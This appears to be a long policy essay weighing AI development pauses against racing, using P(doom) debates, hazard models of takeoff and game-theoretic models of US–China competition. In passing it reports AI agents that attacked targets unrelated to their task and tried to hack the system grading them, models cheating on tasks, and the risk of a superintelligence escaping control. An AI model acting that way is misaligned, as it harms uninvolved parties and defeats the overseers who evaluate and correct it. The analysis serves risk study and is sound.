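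A more serious weakness is that the word "prevent" allows only a yes-or-no answer. A measure that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would not count as preventing extinction, and neither would Plan A, which on Lifland's figures leaves a 28% risk of takeover. Governments often have to choose among measures that reduce the risk without eliminating it, so they need some idea of how much each one helps and what its drawbacks are.

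The researcher Katja Grace argues that talk of P(doom) encourages people to think "AI" carries a single chance of doom, whatever people build and however they build it. She would prefer a separate probability for each route to advanced AI, such as scaling up language models. She adds that by P(doom) people usually mean the risk on the current trajectory, but leave it unclear whether that trajectory includes their own efforts to change it.

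One reader agreed but found even Grace's example too vague, because a useful condition needs a lot of detail. Another said that his own P(doom) already relied on predictions of how the leaders of AI companies would respond to new evidence. He thought that attempts at a pause would make a less responsible organisation more likely to build superintelligence, and that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk. His reply is more useful to a policymaker than his P(doom) would be, because it shows whether he thinks a pause would raise or lower the risk and the most he expects better policy to reduce it. Grace proposes that everyone give this kind of information and keep the probabilities, so people can still weigh a policy's benefits against its drawbacks, which they can't do with answers to Yudkowsky's question.

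### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep such probabilities out of public policy. They don't mind researchers or companies making forecasts, but they think governments owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict. If a government stops companies from releasing open models, for instance, it should be able to give them a better reason than a number someone produced by intuition.

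They consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic and find that no method works here. Insurers estimate risks from past accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The extinction of other animals or the industrial revolution can't show whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

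That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The forecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the first forecaster scoring better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the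 Brier score, another common measure.

This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's distinction between 1% and 0.01%, but it has less force for the higher figures common in the debate. Under the logarithmic rule, the number of forecasts needed to expose a forecaster's habit of never reporting a probability below f grows roughly as 1/f⁴. If f were 20% instead of 1%, hundreds of forecasts could be enough. But those forecasts would be about elections or wars, and Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill at predicting ordinary events may not carry over to AI.

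They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, so they recommend that governments reject them and adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

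A reader pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If the evidence is too thin to support a probability of catastrophe, it also seems too thin to support the claim that restricting AI would make catastrophe more likely. That claim is also an estimate of risk conditional on a policy, though it gives no number. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend it in a later essay. In a footnote, they also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Many people would accept that as a principle of government, but it doesn't show that unrestricted development is safer.

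The same reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Requiring a benefit even at negligible risk rules out anything that works like insurance. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the value of a good future by 1% and cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The rule would be well worth adopting if those figures were right, but it would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test because at zero risk it would lose the 1% and gain nothing.

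A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, who has an obvious interest in the matter, replied that people who refuse to use numbers still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible" that readers understand differently. The manager cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a unique event that forecasters handled well. Metaculus users put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and about 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it began. Some commentators were still writing in February that it would not happen.

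The example is weaker than it looks because Russia had invaded Ukraine before, evidence arrived every week, and the question had an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitical questions like this. The manager argued more persuasively that policymakers should care more about the events that would come before a catastrophe than about the exact distribution of P(doom) figures. Forecasters can say in advance how much each event would change their minds, and others can hold them to it.

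### Are conditional estimates more or less reliable?

An estimate of the risk under a particular policy has most of the uncertainty of a baseline estimate, plus some that comes from predicting the policy's effects. Judging a pause, for example, requires predicting how researchers and rivals would react, and no country has ever paused frontier AI. Even afterwards, people would see only the result of the policy they chose, so a difference of two percentage points between two such estimates means very little.

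But the difference between two risks can be more reliable than either risk alone, because some errors affect both. Someone who exaggerates how hard alignment is will overstate the danger with a pause and without one. Suppose a researcher can't tell whether the baseline risk is 5% or 50%, but thinks that a pause would remove a third of it in either case. She then expects the pause to lower the risk, but doesn't know whether by about 1.7 percentage points or 17. If the pause lost 1% of the value of a good future, she should support it at either baseline, but if it lost 3%, she should support it only at the higher one.

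Lifland, for example, is "very much not confident" in his precise figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D, Hamamoto reports. Such confidence is reasonable only if the remaining doubts affect all the plans in the same way, and doubts about rivals don't. Omar expects a careless competitor to take the lead during an American pause, so he disagrees with Ana about whether the pause helps at all. They would still disagree if they settled every question about alignment.

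Conditional estimates also have the advantage of referring to a definite scenario. The reader who gave the asteroid example noted that climate scientists can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions fairly clearly, because firms have little reason to limit their emissions without outside pressure. AI companies make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what a world without safety efforts would look like. But a government can compare a nine-month age limit with a temporary pause without describing such a world, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

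Some of the assumptions in that comparison can also be checked. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in raw capabilities by about four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress draws on American models and algorithms. New Chinese models will provide evidence on the size of the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The chance that a highly capable AI would seize power is much harder to check.

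Small trials could test other assumptions. The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to try a rule that reserves 5–20% of computing power for published safety research. Such a trial would give some indication of how much useful safety work companies do when required to. This is the main point on which Ana, who puts the risk under a two-year pause at 8%, disagrees with Ruth, who puts it at 19%. The trial could not measure the probability of takeover.

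## When does a pause lower the risk, and when does it raise it?

Ana and Ruth both expect a pause to lower the risk. Other people think a pause could raise the risk even if no rival took advantage of it. To test that claim, suppose the world has only one AI developer, or that all developers stop and restart together.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is the danger per month of using a model of a given capability, so the total danger grows the longer people run the model. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

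A slower schedule with the same advances has the same step hazard but more months of state hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that developers make ten advances, each with a hazard of 0.01, and that having frontier models in use adds 0.005 a month. If the advances take ten months, the cumulative hazard, H, is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If they take twenty months, it is 0.20. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or about 14% on the fast schedule and 18% on the slow one. (H itself can't be the probability, because it can exceed 1. A hazard of 0.1 a month for a year gives H = 1.2 and a probability of 70%.)

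Slowing down raises the risk here because nobody learns anything in the extra ten months. If safety researchers used that time to cut every hazard by a third, H would be about 0.13 and the probability of catastrophe would be 12.5%, lower than on the fast schedule.

While it lasts, a complete stop removes the risk that comes with each new step in AI development. But developers who later resume must still take the same steps, and those steps will be safer only if people know more by then.

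### A year's pause in Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows one frontier laboratory through takeoff. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of losing control for good.

The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. It normally spends 50% on capability research, 45% on serving customers and 5% on safety research. The model then works as follows:

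1. Capability research produces stronger models. Quadrupling its computing power doubles its speed, and better models speed it up further because they help with the research.
2. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. A month of it at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so devoting all of it to safety makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.
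3. The hazard rate at any moment is the state hazard plus the step hazard times the speed of progress, all multiplied by e^(−S). Safety knowledge therefore reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion.
4. The hazard over the whole takeoff adds up to H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.386.

Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. The hazard rate is 0.0047 a month at the start and 1.20 a month at the end.

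A short pause lowers the risk if mA > w, where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from the existing model while everyone waits. At the start of takeoff, m is 0.0861 and A is 1.386, so a month of learning removes about 0.119 of hazard. Waiting adds 0.00235, so the net reduction is 0.117.

A 12-month pause lowers H by less than twelve times that amount, because each month's research acts on a hazard that earlier research has already reduced. The year counts as (1 − e^(−12m))/m ≈ 7.5 effective months, so H falls by about 7.5 × 0.117 ≈ 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. This assumes that computing power stays constant during the pause and that the laboratory then follows its original schedule.

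Gan chose the figure of 8.3% so that the risk would fall to 40%, the AI Futures Project's estimate for a risk cap that works, so the fall is not evidence that a pause would work this well. Treating the cap as a 12-month pause was Gan's own assumption. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

Other values in the same formula show how much depends on this unknown. If the full-speed risk stays at 75%, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff gives these illustrative results:

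| Later hazard removed by a month of safety research | Risk with the pause |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% | 40% |
| 15.8% | 17% |

The level of P(doom) has no effect on whether the pause helps in this model. Multiplying every hazard by the same factor scales A and w equally, so it doesn't change which of mA and w is larger. A pause that cuts the full-speed risk from 75% to 40% would cut a full-speed risk of 10% to about 3.8%, which is a smaller reduction in percentage points.

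### When to pause and how to use the computing power

Pausing for a month becomes less valuable as takeoff proceeds, and after month 15.9 it raises the risk. By then, the existing model is dangerous to keep using, and little hazard lies ahead that new knowledge could reduce.

The effect of a pause also depends on what the laboratory does with the computing power it no longer spends on capability research. If all of it goes to customers, learning falls to half its usual speed, and a pause stops helping after month 14.8. If the freed power goes to safety research, learning is about twice as fast as usual, and a pause helps until month 16.7. A year-long pause at the start of takeoff, with the freed power going to safety research and the original development schedule resuming afterward, leaves a 15% risk.

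Gan finds that an immediate pause is best even if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research over takeoff, which would give developers a reason to wait. A later pause would give no protection against the hazards that come before it. If half of the safety knowledge also becomes useless as models advance, the best starting date moves to month 9.2. A pause starting then lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one.

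The late dates at which a pause becomes harmful depend partly on the simplifying assumption that the state hazard depends only on the capability of the best AI system and the available safety knowledge, whatever the laboratory does with that system. A real government could take a dangerous system out of use or restrict it to supervised research, which would make waiting less dangerous and a late pause more attractive.

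Policies that slow development without stopping it can also raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, which leaves only 7.7% for capability research, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, an age limit on the models that laboratories use for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end of takeoff, when existing models are most dangerous.

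Gan also compares the policies under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and about danger after takeoff. A pause that moves computing power to safety lowers the risk by 21 to 68 points, and minimum shares lower it by 15 to 71. The effect of a risk cap, the AI Futures Project's preferred option, ranges from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24. The cap slows the laboratory only once the hazard is high, which is usually a bad time to wait. In Gan's analysis, the laboratory obeys the cap mainly by slowing down, but another laboratory might obey it by putting more effort into safety early.

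A cap also requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge. Suppose a government promises to keep the hazard below about 5% a month and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. Without safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the permitted level, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the work takes about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months (the usual 18 plus the 12 of delay), so no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

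One policy keeps them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At 69% productivity, the risk is 8%. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of five years' service because computing power and capability are much greater by the end.

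### When faster progress is safer

A pause could also prolong dangers that better technology would end. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies technology as a whole over centuries. In its simplest model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe, and civilisation passes through every level once. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it lowers the total risk even if the yearly risk rises at first. A civilisation that stops forever at a level with any risk will eventually suffer a catastrophe.

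This result assumes that technology eventually becomes safe enough for long-term survival to be possible. A second version of the model gives a reason to expect this. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so a government that weighs consumption against safety spends more on safety. Risk rises at first and later falls. With illustrative figures, including a risk of 0.1% a year today, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 66%.

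The argument has three important limits:

- It applies to technology as a whole. If a dangerous technology speeds up while the tools for controlling it improve at their old pace, acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero. An AI pause that lets alignment research continue is a selective slowdown, so the argument doesn't count against it.
- It works best for state hazard. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly people develop it, speed makes no difference, though stopping before the dangerous technologies would help.
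- The second version assumes that governments choose the best balance between consumption and safety. Bad enough policy could make faster progress more dangerous.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025, revised version) concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. That counts against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI development in 2026 is slower than the safest rate.

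Their figure of 0.1% a year also gives a rough idea of the risk a delay might add. If a one-year AI pause prolonged every other man-made danger by a full year, it would add about a tenth of a percentage point. The pause would still lower the total risk if it cut AI risk by more than that.

### The 2023 dispute, three years on

The 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause set off a dispute about whether a pause would backfire. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would weaken safety research and make later progress more abrupt. She also expected research to move underground or to countries with looser rules, which could not happen if every developer stopped.

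She also argued that a pause would limit the feedback available to alignment researchers. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they need to watch it fail, correct it and try again. Under a pause, researchers could have tested their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which in her view developers could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They worked mostly on theory, which she thought had achieved little or even done harm by spreading mistaken ideas.

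Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a pause would have been premature in 2023. He compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

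The models of 2026 give researchers more to study. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Researchers could not have examined a failure like that in GPT-4. But having more to study doesn't guarantee fast progress, and Amodei doesn't estimate how much a year of research would reduce the danger. His argument could also justify waiting again, because next year's models may be even more informative. In Gan's model, rising productivity made waiting worthwhile only if early knowledge also lost much of its value.

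The attack also weakens Belrose's case for optimism about alignment. She argued that training would almost certainly make a secret plan to kill people less likely, because developers have full access to the numbers inside a neural network and training adjusts those numbers directly. But agents that had gone through extensive training still pursued goals their developers did not want. The damage was small, and nobody has shown that the agents were hiding a long-term plan, so the attack is evidence that alignment is unreliable, but not that AIs form secret plans to kill people.

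Her second argument was about overhang, meaning improvements that build up unused during a pause and make progress unusually fast afterwards. She expected the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, a 16-fold increase over a decade. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, AI capabilities could jump before anyone had tested intermediate systems. At the same rate, a six-month pause would add only about 15%, so this part of the argument is much stronger against long pauses than short ones.

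Laboratories also buy more chips each year, which increases the overhang from a short pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples during a 12-month pause. If the laboratory then puts its usual share of computing power into capability research, it partly catches up, and a pause at the start of takeoff delays the end by only 5.2 months.

This catching up can reduce the risk even if researchers learn nothing during the pause, because the laboratory later spends fewer months with dangerous models in use. In that case, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause in which researchers learn nothing raises the risk only if it begins after month 12.8. This result depends on the assumption that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If people make more mistakes when capabilities jump, as Belrose believes, catching up could raise the risk. Making the laboratory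 resume at its original pace would avoid the problem, but she doubts that governments would lift a pause so carefully.

Algorithms can create an overhang as well. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause work on capabilities, the most useful chips and important new algorithms. He was much less sure about a partial pause. A ban on large training runs might leave researchers free to improve algorithms and existing models, and progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended or developers found a way around it. Badly designed rules might also drive out the people who worry most about safety, because those people would be the most likely to obey.

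The overhang objection, that a pause would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump, is weaker if progress would be abrupt anyway. Belrose assumed that AI would advance gradually without a pause, partly because each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain. But Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If that continues, a sudden jump could come even without a pause.

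Nikola Jurkovic expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027, which would leave less time to act. He thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. He therefore argues that if the leading company would fail to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe often requires a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. This fits Gan's finding that early pauses are usually better, but the urgency depends on Jurkovic's short timeline.

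Supporters of a limited pause sometimes defend it as a stopgap that would make stronger rules possible. In the discussion under *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose replied that they can't assume those rules will follow, and must consider whether a pause that doesn't lead to them would be worse than no pause. Her challenge is fair, but such a pause could still help, depending on whether researchers use the time well and how developers resume.

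### A halt until developers can show safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt with no fixed end date. Its position statement, *The Problem*, describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, gives the reasons in more detail.

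They argue that developers don't know how to give an AI system a particular goal. Training sets billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can tell from them why a model made a choice or how it would behave in a new situation. Developers also haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into harmful answers or stopping models from cheating on tasks. Harder problems will probably appear only when AI is so capable that people can't recover from a failure. Regulators don't know how to align such systems either, so licensing the systems would not make them safe.

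Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That comparison supports strong precautions, but the case for a halt depends on their claim that nothing else would reduce the danger enough.

Their proposed agreement tries to prevent overhang by restricting both computing power and research:

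- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. By their estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that for its R1 model. People could keep using existing models.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Groups of more than 16 advanced chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities.
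- Governments would ban research on algorithms that advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to enforce.

The AI Futures Project's plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until a target date of 2040. If safety research goes badly, the risk at that date will be higher. Under MIRI's proposal, the halt would last longer instead. This protects people better if alignment is hard, but the halt could last decades, and nobody can say in advance how much people would lose by waiting.

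Even a permanent pause leaves some risk if existing AI systems are dangerous. In Gan's model, stopping permanently at the beginning of takeoff still carries a risk of about 2.7%, because the existing AI remains a hazard while researchers learn to control it. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, little time remains to stop before that point.

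Enforcing a pause also carries risks. Belrose thinks a global body strong enough to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny, which would itself be a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but think the present course carries a greater risk of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI report, rates a halt as low in risk from loss of control, misuse and war, but medium in risk from a lasting bad regime. These ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt.

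It is also unclear how anyone could prove that a stronger system would be safe without building one, and if nobody can, the pause may never end. A participant in the discussion of *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* replied that developers who keep scaling face the same problem, because the only extra evidence they get is whether they are still alive, which comes too late if they are not. This goes too far, because stronger models can fail in ways that people survive and learn from, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But such failures help only if they happen before an irreversible one.

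Karnofsky's ideal pause would end once people knew how to advance AI a limited amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would start again before the risk grew. Developers would have to show only that the next step was safe, and could study each new model before going further. He thought that learning to take even one such step safely might take decades.

### Conditions that decide whether a pause helps

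If no rival gains from a pause, its effect on the risk depends on these conditions:

- Safety research must reduce future danger by more than existing models add while people wait. At the start of takeoff in Gan's model, research that removed just 0.2% of later hazard a month would be enough. By month 16, even 8.3% would not.
- What researchers learn from today's models must still work on much stronger ones.
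- Late in takeoff, the freed computing power must go to safety research. Between months 15.9 and 16.7 in Gan's model, a pause lowers the risk only if it does.
- If sudden advances are more dangerous than gradual ones, developers must resume slowly, and the pause should also cover chips and algorithms.
- The fall in AI risk must be larger than any increase in other risks, including dangers that better technology would have ended sooner and tyranny by whoever enforces the pause.

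## How is misalignment weighed against a rival getting there first?

Pauses look different once a rival can keep going. In the American debate, that rival is nearly always China.

### A formula for the trade-off

Four estimates describe the choice between racing and slowing down:

- q is the chance that the rival reaches superintelligence first.
- m is the chance that one's own superintelligence is misaligned and causes a catastrophe.
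- r is the same chance for the rival's superintelligence.
- v is how bad the future would be if the rival won and kept control of its AI, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a catastrophe).

The expected loss is then (1 − q)m + q[r + (1 − r)v]. In this illustrative case, r is 0.3, and slowing down halves one's own risk but makes the rival four times as likely to win.

| | q | m | Expected loss if v = 0.2 | Expected loss if v = 0 |
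|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.21 |
| Slowing | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.18 |

The estimates of misalignment are the same in both columns, but racing is slightly better if v is 0.2 and slowing is better if v is 0.

When v is 0, the expected loss equals the probability of catastrophe, which racing raises from 18% to 21%. Racing also cuts the chance of living under the rival's controlled AI from 28% to 7%. Since the first change is 3 percentage points and the second is 21, someone should race only if she thinks living under the rival's AI is at least a seventh as bad as a catastrophe.

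Omar, who fears a careless rival, has a different reason to race. If r is above 0.4 in this example, racing lowers the probability of catastrophe itself, so he should race even if he wouldn't mind the rival winning safely. Evidence that the rival had become more careful could change his mind, but it would matter less to someone who fears what the rival would do with an obedient superintelligence.

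*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example with a very high v. The United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. But if r is 0.3 and v is 0.2, the expected loss from holding back is 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088, which is less than the 0.1 from going ahead, so a government facing the same odds should wait. The physicist Arthur Compton went further in preferring a rival's dominance to the risk of extinction. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

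### When the rival responds

The table treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is also choosing whether to race or slow down. If racing scares the rival into speeding up, q might rise to 0.2 and r to 0.5. With v at 0.2, the expected loss from racing would then be 0.28. If slowing persuades the rival to slow too, q might be 0.1 and r 0.15, and the expected loss from slowing would be 0.122. These changes are far larger than the original difference of 0.012 between the two options.

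"Racing to the Precipice" (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build superintelligence and decide how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, teams are most tempted to cut corners when they are close in progress. Knowing more about a rival's progress can also raise the danger, because a team that sees a competitor just behind knows that much more caution would lose it the lead.

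*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by letting a catastrophe be much worse than defeat. Two states each choose once between pausing and racing. Racing gives a state an advantage over a rival that pauses, but if the racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Pausing removes that risk. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. Compared with a safe victory, a state loses W in a defeat and 1 + C in a catastrophe, so v = W/(1 + C).

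The game has four possible "strategic worlds". The examples below apply its formulas to invented values of v. If both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning an even contest, while the leader has an 88% chance of winning an uneven one.

| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Uneven contest, v = 0.2 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | Even contest, v = 0.2 |
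| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Uneven contest, v = 0.3 |
| Preemption | Both race | Even contest, v = 0.5 |

In the even contest, a state will pause alone only if v is below about 0.10, but it will match a rival's pause if v is below about 0.39. Between those values, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, since a follower that pauses will almost certainly lose. In the uneven contest, the leader will pause alone if v is below about 0.42, but the follower will match that pause only if v is below about 0.22.

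A pause looks better in this game than it would in reality because it makes the winner's superintelligence perfectly safe. The game also ends when one state wins, though the loser might go on to build a dangerous system. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as worse than they used to think, citing the expert warnings, safety summits and new safety institutes since 2023. These developments are evidence of growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still think losing to its rival would be worse than taking a 15% risk.

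### How long a country can pause alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country to the takeoff model from the previous section. This follower starts six months behind and progresses both through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. The borrowed ideas close about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. They supply 81% of the follower's progress at first, but if the leader stops, they contribute less as the gap narrows. The follower then relies mainly on its own research, which is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. Catching up with the stopped leader therefore takes 12 months, twice the original lag.

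The 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project and used to work out how quickly ideas must spread. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to borrow ideas would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

In the model, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the freed computing power for safety research. These figures assume that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening against its project. If the follower completes its own takeoff too, the risk is 99% with a race and 94% with the pause. The case for a unilateral pause therefore depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI.

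Some domestic safety rules increase the global risk in this model. A monthly risk cap lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, and an age limit on the models that laboratories use for research lowers it to 68%. But when a follower is racing, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the age limit raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems with less safety knowledge. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly and reduces the global risk to 41%.

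### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies should have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that the United States can secure one if it acts soon. The essay compares that future with one in which Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind. In a close race, Anthropic argues, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A larger lead could therefore reduce m as well as q. Anthropic also thinks the United States would have more influence over AI safety in China if it negotiated from a strong position.

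The company gives reasons to worry about both r and v. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show weak protection against misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a Chinese superintelligence would be misaligned. On v, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* similarly warns that a decisive Chinese victory would probably leave one dictator in charge of the world.

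Much of what Anthropic proposes would slow China rather than speed up American development. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling and close the loophole that lets Chinese companies use restricted chips in foreign data centres. It also wants action against "distillation attacks", in which laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them.

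Such measures could make slowing down less risky. If they reduced q from 0.4 to 0.2 in the illustrative case, with v still at 0.2, the expected loss from slowing would fall from 0.236 to 0.168, well below the 0.224 from racing. Similarly, in Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas reach the follower lets the leader pause for about 15 months and lowers the global risk from 29% to 18%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A bigger problem is that a lead helps safety only if the leading companies use the extra time for safety work, and competition among American companies gives them a reason not to.

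It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, an example that Roussel and colleagues cite from an American think tank. Anthropic says that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, but also that government policy gives high priority to using AI throughout the economy. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If China is mainly trying to put AI to use, or lacks the chips to overtake, an American slowdown would raise q by much less than supporters of racing fear. If q were 0.15 after slowing, the expected loss in the illustrative case would be only 0.151.

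### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make it extremely dangerous. Racing makes sense, they say, only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. But then a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished.

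They see three ways to avoid this, none of them attractive. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but huge data centres are easy to spot. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is too close for the leader to spare time for safety. Espionage could also erase the lead, and preventing it would give the rival more reason to attack.

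A decisive advantage would also probably require a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Control methods designed for weaker systems might then fail, and there would be little time to invent new ones. Finally, a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies would give the few people controlling it enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to protect.

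The formula leaves out this last danger because it treats a safe victory as no loss. Suppose the concentration of power makes a future in which one's own side controls superintelligence a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. If v is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.296 from racing and 0.290 from slowing, so slowing becomes slightly better.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather race whatever the other does. The difference affects how good verification must be. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race is worth 1, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect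 could be enough. If racing alone were worth 11, each state would do better to race even if it were certain the other would hold back, so a treaty would need penalties.

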